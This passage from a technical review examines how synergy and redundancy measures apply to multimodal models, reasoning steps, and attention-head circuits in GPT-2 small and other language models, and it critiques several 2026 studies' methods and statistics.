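| MMBench (general questions) | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.809 |
| POPE (false claims about objects) | 0.742 | −0.009 | 0.744 |
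| Reefknot (false claims about relations) | 0.357 | 0.313 | 0.459 |
| PMC-VQA (medical questions) | 0.432 | 0.406 | 0.400 |

On the first two datasets, the more accurate models had more synergy. On the other two, the relation between accuracy and synergy was weaker, and for Reefknot it was not statistically significant. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the first two tasks depend on combining the image with the text, while the other two depend more on knowledge the model has from language.

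They present the last column as a check on this interpretation, but it is only partly independent. Since the image's unique information was small, synergy is close to the information lost when noise replaces the image. For this reason alone, models with high synergy should lose more accuracy without the image.

Because redundancy was low, it also cancelled little of the synergy when the two were subtracted. Redundancy minus synergy had a correlation of −0.757 with accuracy on MMBench, close in size to the 0.750 for synergy alone. An analyst could have drawn much the same conclusion from interaction information, without choosing a definition of redundancy.

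The InternVL and Qwen models consistently had more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text. Within a family, larger models often had both higher accuracy and a larger share of synergy. For example, the share rose by 36.8 percentage points between InternVL2.5's 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions, and accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Between Qwen2.5-VL's 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions, however, the share fell by 6.3 points while accuracy rose by 1.3.

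Xiu and colleagues also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 and measured four checkpoints in each of its two stages. Synergy stayed low in the first stage, which changes only the part that translates image codes for the language model. It rose in the second stage, when the language model learned to follow instructions about images. The target of the measurement was the model's answers, so low synergy in the first stage is not evidence that the image codes lacked useful information.

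### Steps of written reasoning

PID can also measure whether a step in a model's written reasoning adds anything to the earlier steps. SLIDER, a method by Halder and colleagues, uses the current step as one source, all the text before it as the other, and the final answer as the target. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier text is more than 1.25 times the larger of its unique information and its synergy.

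A single piece of reasoning has no probability distribution, so Halder and colleagues create one. A language model rewrites the problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. A second model converts each text into a vector. A clustering program then sorts the vectors for the current step into ten groups, and does the same for the earlier text and for the answer. The joint frequencies of these groups are used as the probabilities for PID.

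Fifty examples are very few for 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible combinations. The usual formula for the bias of interaction information gives 729/100 ≈ 7.3 nats, while ten groups can hold at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats of information about the answer. The formula does not apply with so little data, but the result suggests that errors may be as large as the quantities being measured. Shuffling the answers would show how large these errors are.

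On PRMBench, a dataset in which annotators have marked redundant steps, the PID method was correct in 61.9% of cases, compared with 48.4% for a measure of information gain and 51.6% for the similarity between the texts' vectors. PID therefore detects some repetition that the simpler measures miss, but it is still wrong in almost four cases in ten.

The correlations with length are much higher. Halder and colleagues counted the repetitive steps in each solution to a set of school mathematics problems, then averaged the counts over solutions of similar length. The rank correlation between these averages and length was 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. But longer solutions usually have more steps that could count as repetitive, so even a detector that marked steps at random would produce a positive correlation. The proportion of repetitive steps would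 be a fairer measure.

The same objection applies to their training experiment. They built training sets with more or less repetition by choosing between two solutions to each of 1,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the less repetitive sets wrote shorter solutions with similar accuracy, and the correlation between repetition in the training data and the length of the model's solutions was 0.98. Selecting the shorter solution each time might have had the same effect, so the experiment needs a comparison with that simpler rule to show what PID contributes.

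## Interactions between components inside trained networks

Researchers have applied both families of measures to attention heads. A common test case is indirect object identification, in which a language model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task is usually studied in GPT-2 small, an early model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The usual payoff is the margin, the model's score (logit) for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one.

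Wang and colleagues had earlier identified the heads responsible and named them after their functions. Previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads help detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use that information to steer later heads away from the repeated name. Name-movers copy the name they attend to into the output.

### All coalitions of ten heads

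Aghilar and colleagues applied Stochastic Hi-Fi, which compares a component's gains in different contexts, to ten of these heads. They ran all 1,024 coalitions on 30 prompts and repeated this for five samples of prompts. They removed the absent heads by mean ablation and left the model's other 134 heads intact.

For each pair of heads, synergy is again the size of the most positive second difference and redundancy is the size of the most negative, but these are now second differences of the margin. The table gives the average synergy and redundancy of pairs with each combination of roles. The last two columns come from a second run with 26 heads.

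| Roles of the two heads | Synergy, 10 heads | Redundancy, 10 heads | Synergy, 26 heads | Redundancy, 26 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two name-movers | 0.272 | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.236 |
| Name-mover, S-inhibition | 0.203 | 0.166 | 0.419 | 0.110 |
| Name-mover, induction | 0.201 | 0.203 | 0.314 | 0.124 |
| Name-mover, duplicate-token | 0.118 | 0.149 | 0.198 | 0.136 |
| Name-mover, previous-token | 0.071 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.040 |
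| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 | 0.148 | 0.158 |
| S-inhibition, induction | 0.383 | 0.003 | 0.475 | 0.045 |
| S-inhibition, duplicate-token | 0.266 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.146 |
| S-inhibition, previous-token | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.141 | 0.029 |
| Induction, duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.226 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Induction, previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| Duplicate-token, previous-token | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

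The clearest results match the known circuit. Induction and S-inhibition heads work in sequence and have the most synergy in both runs. The induction head and the duplicate-token head both detect the repeated name, so either can partly replace the other. In the first run, this pair has redundancy but no synergy.

Aghilar and colleagues also predicted that heads with the same role would be mainly redundant, and they report that this prediction holds. But their ten-head results show more synergy than redundancy, both among name-movers and among S-inhibition heads, and in the 26-head run the two are nearly equal. They also name heads 5.5 and 7.3 (head 5 in layer 5 and head 3 in layer 7, counting from zero) as the most synergistic pair, with a synergy minus redundancy of about 0.193. However, the four pairs with the same combination of roles average 0.383 − 0.003 = 0.380, which is higher than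 the value for the top pair, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

The larger run is probably less reliable, because it has about 67 million possible coalitions, too many to run them all. Both runs contain the same four S-inhibition heads, but the average synergy among those heads fell from 0.200 in the smaller run to 0.148 in the larger one. A complete search on the same prompts could not have produced this drop, because the larger run includes every context from the smaller one, with the 16 extra heads intact. Either the search missed some of the most extreme contexts, or the prompts differed.

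### Heads that help only in company

The next table gives the gains of single heads in the ten-head run. The solo gain is the change in the margin from restoring one head while the other nine stay ablated. The unique part is the head's smallest gain across all contexts.

| Head | Role | Solo gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name-mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
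| 9.6 | name-mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| 10.0 | name-mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.222 | 0.135 | 0.087 | 0.430 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.457 | 0.366 | 0.091 | 0.673 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.422 | 0.274 | 0.148 | 0.848 |
| 5.5 | induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 3.0 | duplicate-token | 0.320 | 0.156 | 0.164 | 0.796 |
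| 4.11 | previous-token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |

Heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11 look useless or slightly harmful when restored alone, but in their best contexts they raise the margin by 0.783, 0.534 and 0.441. The circuit suggests that the two name-movers, 10.0 and 9.9, don't help alone because they can copy either name and need the S-inhibition heads to steer them to the right one.

Aghilar and colleagues say that ordinary single-head patching misses these three heads. This is true of their patching, which restores one head to a damaged circuit. Many studies instead remove one head from an intact network, which measures the gain in a different context and could well detect a name-mover.

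Head 9.6 raises the margin by at most 0.191 and lowers it by up to 1.214. The paper interprets the negative value as evidence that 9.6 is a backup name-mover, although its tables list 9.6 as an ordinary name-mover. A backup should have little effect while the primary heads work and a positive effect when they fail, so its effect should not be strongly negative in either case. According to the paper, removing 9.6 improves the margin while the other name-movers are intact. If so, 9.6 may be copying the wrong name when some S-inhibition heads are missing.

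The 26-head run supports this distinction. Its six documented backup heads have redundant parts of only 0.021 to 0.188. The largest redundant parts, 3.068 and 2.701, belong to two negative name-movers, heads known for lowering the score of the correct name. Restoring either one alone raises the margin by more than 1, but in their worst contexts they lower it by 2.0 and 1.5. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites earlier work on a head in GPT-2 small that pushes down the model's own leading guess. Such a head would help when the damaged model favors the wrong name and hurt when the working model favors the right one. A single head's redundant part can therefore be large because the head's effect changes sign, even if no other head can replace it.

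### Backups and counterweights

A more direct way to find backup heads is to remove the primary heads and see which others become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three primary name-movers lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight documented backups rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals.

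The method ranks heads by how much the effect of ablating them grows after the primary heads are removed. If D(M) is the change in the model's outputs when a set M of heads is removed, the change in one head's effect equals the sum of the Möbius coefficients of D for sets made up of this head and one or more of the primary heads. The sum includes coefficients of every order, but the method needs only four sets of runs, one for each combination of keeping or removing the head and keeping or removing the primary heads. For a single primary head, the sum is the ordinary second difference with all other heads present. Damage has the opposite sign from performance, so a backup's positive coefficient for damage corresponds to a negative interaction for the margin, as with the two keys.

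Two further tests support the claim that these heads do the repair. When the researchers removed the primary heads but held the documented backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. When they instead removed 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the primary heads in depth and in the damage they cause, the ranking identified the backups no better than chance (an average of 0.40, against 0.5 for chance).

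Ahmad and colleagues question whether such heads switch on at all. They argue that many components already oppose the primary signal in the intact network and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. Their experiments vary the signal gradually. A dose λ of +1 leaves the primary component at its normal value, 0 removes the information that distinguishes the two possible answers, and −1 replaces it with the information for the wrong answer. If a later component responds in proportion, its contribution to the correct answer follows a straight line,

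E(λ) = own + γλ.

A component that switches on only after a failure would instead show a flat section followed by a rise. In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a slope γ reliably different from zero. Of these 68, 52 had a negative slope, and the paper calls them counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ±½ with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the names task followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

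The slope is a second difference, the component's contribution with the primary signal minus its contribution without it. A negative interaction can therefore come from a backup component that takes over when the signal is removed or from a component that then opposes the answer less, and ablation at one strength cannot distinguish them. The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence that the components oppose the answer in normal use, since a component that always helps can also have a negative slope. As a group, the documented backups already had a direct effect of +0.57 on the margin before anything was removed.

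### Contributions of whole paths

Attention heads and neurons affect the output through many routes, some of which raise it and some of which lower it. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores each route from an input to the output separately. The method extends Integrated Gradients by multiplying the derivatives along a route at each point between the baseline and the input, then adding up the results. The scores of all routes sum to the change in the output, and the scores of routes that start at one input sum to that input's Integrated Gradients score.

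The paper's small example, d = a + b − ab, where a hidden unit c computes the product ab, illustrates the relation to Möbius coefficients. With a baseline of zero and a = b = 1, the inputs have Möbius coefficients of 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair.

| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| a → d | 1 |
| b → d | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1/2 |
| b → c → d | −1/2 |

The two paths through c share the pair's coefficient of −1. If we treat the four paths as players, the two paths through c have a joint coefficient of −1, because c is zero unless both are present. Their Shapley values are −1/2 each, the same as their path contributions. Liu and colleagues point out this agreement, but it does not hold for every function. If c computed a²b instead, the path contributions would be −2/3 and −1/3, while the Shapley values would still be −1/2 each.

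A path contribution is thus a score for one player, where each player is a whole path. It includes a share of any joint effects but does not show them separately. The paper describes positive and negative paths that cancel as interacting, but cancelling paths need not interact in the sense of an interaction index. If one path always adds 3 to the output and another always subtracts 3, they cancel completely, but their second difference is 0 − 3 + 3 + 0 = 0, so the index counts no interaction between them.

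Cancellation is still worth detecting because it can hide active components. Liu and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 128 neurons to recognize handwritten digits. One neuron in the first layer was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". Its 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths to the output made large positive and negative contributions that nearly canceled. The researchers also found opposing contributions among pairs of attention heads in an image model, with signs that varied between inputs.

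The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. The paper's search algorithm finds the strongest paths by calculating upper limits for groups of paths and examining the most promising group first. On a laptop, it handled a 12-layer network with about 10^28 paths.

### Synergy in the middle layers

The main information-theoretic study of components in language models, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), starts by recording activity without specifying a task or removing any components. The researchers gave models 60 short prompts, from correcting grammar to inventing a sport for Mars, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token, they recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector, so each prompt produced one series of 100 numbers per head.

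They then applied integrated information decomposition (ΦID) to every pair of heads, treating successive tokens as time steps. They measured synergy as the information that is synergistic at one token and remains so at the next, and redundancy as the information that stays redundant. For each head, they averaged both measures over time, prompts and partner heads. They then ranked the heads by each average and subtracted one rank from the other.

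Attention heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in early and late layers ranked as redundant. The pattern appeared in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite. In saved versions of Pythia-1B from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start and emerged gradually, so it depends on training and not on the architecture alone.

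The researchers also tested whether the synergistic heads matter more to the model's behavior. In all four models, ablating heads in order of their synergy rank changed the predicted token probabilities more than ablating them in random order. They also added random noise to a quarter of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones.

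The last experiment compared training only the most synergistic half of the attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with training only the most redundant half or a random half, with five runs for each. With reinforcement learning, the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy on MATH. The effect sizes (Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation between runs) were about 1.4 against the random half and 5.0 against the redundant half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the three choices did not differ significantly.

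### Do the scores measure synergy?

A head's output is a vector, and its length does not indicate its direction. Two heads can write opposite vectors of the same length, or the same kind of content in different amounts. The researchers acknowledge that using only the length is a simplification. The scores describe how strongly heads act over time, so a high score does not mean that two heads combine the information they read.

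The redundancy measure causes a more serious problem. Riedl and Rosas state that the study used minimum mutual information (MMI), although the study's methods section gives the formula for I_min. With MMI, ΦID can assign synergy to two unrelated series, as it did for two unrelated bits that keep their values. If each head's output length predicts only its own next value, with a bits of information for one head and b bits for the other, the information that stays synergistic is twice the smaller of a and b, and none stays redundant. For jointly normal values with a correlation of 0.8 between successive tokens, a and b are both 0.74 bits, so two unrelated heads have a synergy score of 1.47 bits.

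A head whose activity changes slowly can thus appear highly synergistic with many other heads. The Pythia result does not rule this out, because training could make activity in the middle layers more persistent. One test would be to pair each head's series with another head's series from a different prompt. Any synergy that remained would come from persistence, since the two series would come from separate runs. The study does not report such a test.

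Ranks also discard the amounts of synergy and redundancy. Synergies of 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02 bits produce the same ranks as 0.1, 1 and 10 bits, and some heads must rank highest in every network. A head with more redundancy than synergy in bits can still count as synergistic if other heads have even more redundancy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, avoided this by subtracting the scores themselves instead of their ranks. In Qwen3-8B they again found the most synergistic heads in the middle layers, so the pattern does not depend on ranking. In Gemma 3 12B, removing the most synergistic heads reduced accuracy the most, followed by removing random heads and then the most redundant heads. But their scores use the same output lengths and the same two ΦID parts, so this agreement does not resolve the objection about persistence.

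The ablation and training results show that the ranking picks out important heads, but not that synergy makes them important. The ranking is closely related to depth, and middle layers may be important for mathematical reasoning regardless of their synergy. A fairer test would compare heads with high and low synergy within the same layers.

In the fine-tuning experiment, the advantage over random heads is uncertain, because an effect size of 1.4 with five runs in each group corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04. The much larger advantage over the redundant half may arise mainly because early and late layers are a poor place to train. The researchers also kept the best of six checkpoints from each run, judged by the same MATH benchmark that they report, which raises the accuracy of every group. If accuracy fluctuates independently between checkpoints, this selection also reduces the spread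 between runs by about a third, which would increase the effect size by about half even if the gap in mean accuracy between groups stayed the same.

### Synergy as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas use this study, which Rosas co-wrote, as their first example in an argument about emergence, the idea that a system has properties its parts lack. They propose that a system's behavior is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. This criterion would make claims of emergence testable. It would also avoid a common objection to earlier claims about language models, that they depend on how a benchmark scores performance.

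One of their tests needs no definition of redundancy. The analyst chooses a quantity V that describes the whole system, such as the sum or the parity of its parts, and calculates

Ψ = I(V now; V next) − the sum over all parts i of I(Xi now; V next).

A positive Ψ means that V predicts its own future better than the separate parts do in total. If two bits change at random but their XOR stays the same, and V is the XOR, then Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the bits are copies of each other that never change, and V is their common value, then Ψ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Redundancy lowers Ψ, so a negative value does not rule out synergy.

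The study of attention heads does not meet the proposed standard, which requires information about an outcome relevant to the task. The study instead measures the information that two heads carry about their own future activity. The paper also notes that the study covers only pairs, so it cannot detect synergy that requires three or more heads. Synergy is also an easy minimum requirement to meet. Two independent coin flips have at least half a bit of synergy about their total, but few people would call a sum emergent.

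In earlier work from 2022, Ehrlich and colleagues used a task-relevant target, the correct label of an image. Their measure, representational complexity, is the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of information about the label. It is calculated by multiplying each part of a partial information decomposition (PID) by the smallest number of neurons that provides it, adding the results, and dividing by the total information. Three neurons that each copy the label would score 1, since any one of them is enough.

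In networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, complexity fell from layer to layer and also during training, so information about the label became available from fewer neurons. This is compatible with the growth of synergy in language models, because the targets and the networks differ. The complexity value also depends on how redundancy is defined. These results use shared exclusions, under which redundancy can be negative. For the XOR of two bits, the complexity is then −0.585 + 0.585 + 0.585 + 2 × 0.415 = 1.415, although determining the XOR always requires both bits.

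### Synergy heads in models that read images

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, look for interactions between image and text within a single head. They calculate the head's output with both inputs intact, then with noise in place of the image, then the text, then both. They measure how similar each output is to the one with both inputs intact, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on the angle between the vectors.

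The paper uses PID's vocabulary but computes synergy as a second difference, v(image and text) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither), where v(S) is the similarity when the inputs in S are intact. This quantity can be negative, and the paper says it is not a true measure of synergy.

The classification of heads hardly uses this term. Heads that respond mostly to the image count as visual heads, those that respond mostly to the text count as language heads, and the rest count as synergy heads. A head that adds contributions of similar size from the image and the text could therefore count as a synergy head even if the two don't interact.

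In these mixed heads, the balance between image and text differed when the model described things that were not in the picture. The number and strength of the visual and language heads were less closely related to such errors. Rescaling the image and text signals in the mixed heads to restore the balance reduced the errors in several models. This is evidence that the balance affects the errors, but the evidence does not depend on whether the heads are synergistic.

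### Two meanings of redundancy

In ablation studies, an attention head is redundant if other heads compensate when it is removed. In information studies, it is redundant if other heads carry the same information, so that their activity predicts either its activity or the same target. A head can be redundant in either sense without being redundant in the other.

The information two heads share does not show whether one can replace the other. Suppose two heads always carry the same bit and the network adds their outputs. Each head perfectly predicts the other, but removing one halves the total and nothing makes up for the loss. Suppose instead that a backup head outputs zero on every input until the primary head fails. In the intact network its output has zero entropy, so it shares no information with any other head, yet it can fully replace the primary one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves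 that such a backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head in its activation, derivative and the effect of ablating it alone.

Qin and colleagues use "redundant" in two other ways. They call a head causally redundant if replacing its output with noise barely changes its layer's output, and information redundant if its own output barely changes when noise replaces both the image and the text. Neither test involves another head that could take over, so the first identifies unimportant heads and the second identifies unresponsive ones.

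The noise test by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They found that disturbing redundant heads had little effect, which they attribute to the robustness that redundancy provides. But they disturbed a quarter of all heads at once, including many that shared information with each other. If those heads had been each other's backups, disturbing them together should have considerably hurt performance. Either their backups were among the other heads, or these heads matter little for the task. Bouchaffra's entropy scores cannot resolve this ambiguity, since the small sample could produce the apparent redundancy by itself.

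*Conditional Co-Ablation* again provides the closest comparison, ranking the same heads by ablation and by co-activation, the tendency to be active together. The two rankings identified the documented backups almost equally well, with scores of 0.941 for ablation and 0.93 for co-activation. But the results differed when the researchers removed each ranking's top eight heads along with the primary heads. The resulting margin differed from the margin after removing the documented backups by 0.99 for the heads chosen by ablation, 1.79 for those chosen by co-activation and 1.24 for random heads. Heads that are active together may be good candidates for backups, but co-activation alone does not show which heads will take over.

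Co-activation is also much simpler than an information decomposition. As of December 2026, no study appears to measure both informational redundancy and backup effects for the same pairs of heads. The ten-head experiment would be a convenient starting point, because the ablation results for all 45 pairs already exist. Researchers would only need to record the heads' outputs on many more prompts, estimate how much information each pair shares about the correct name, and compare these estimates with the second differences.
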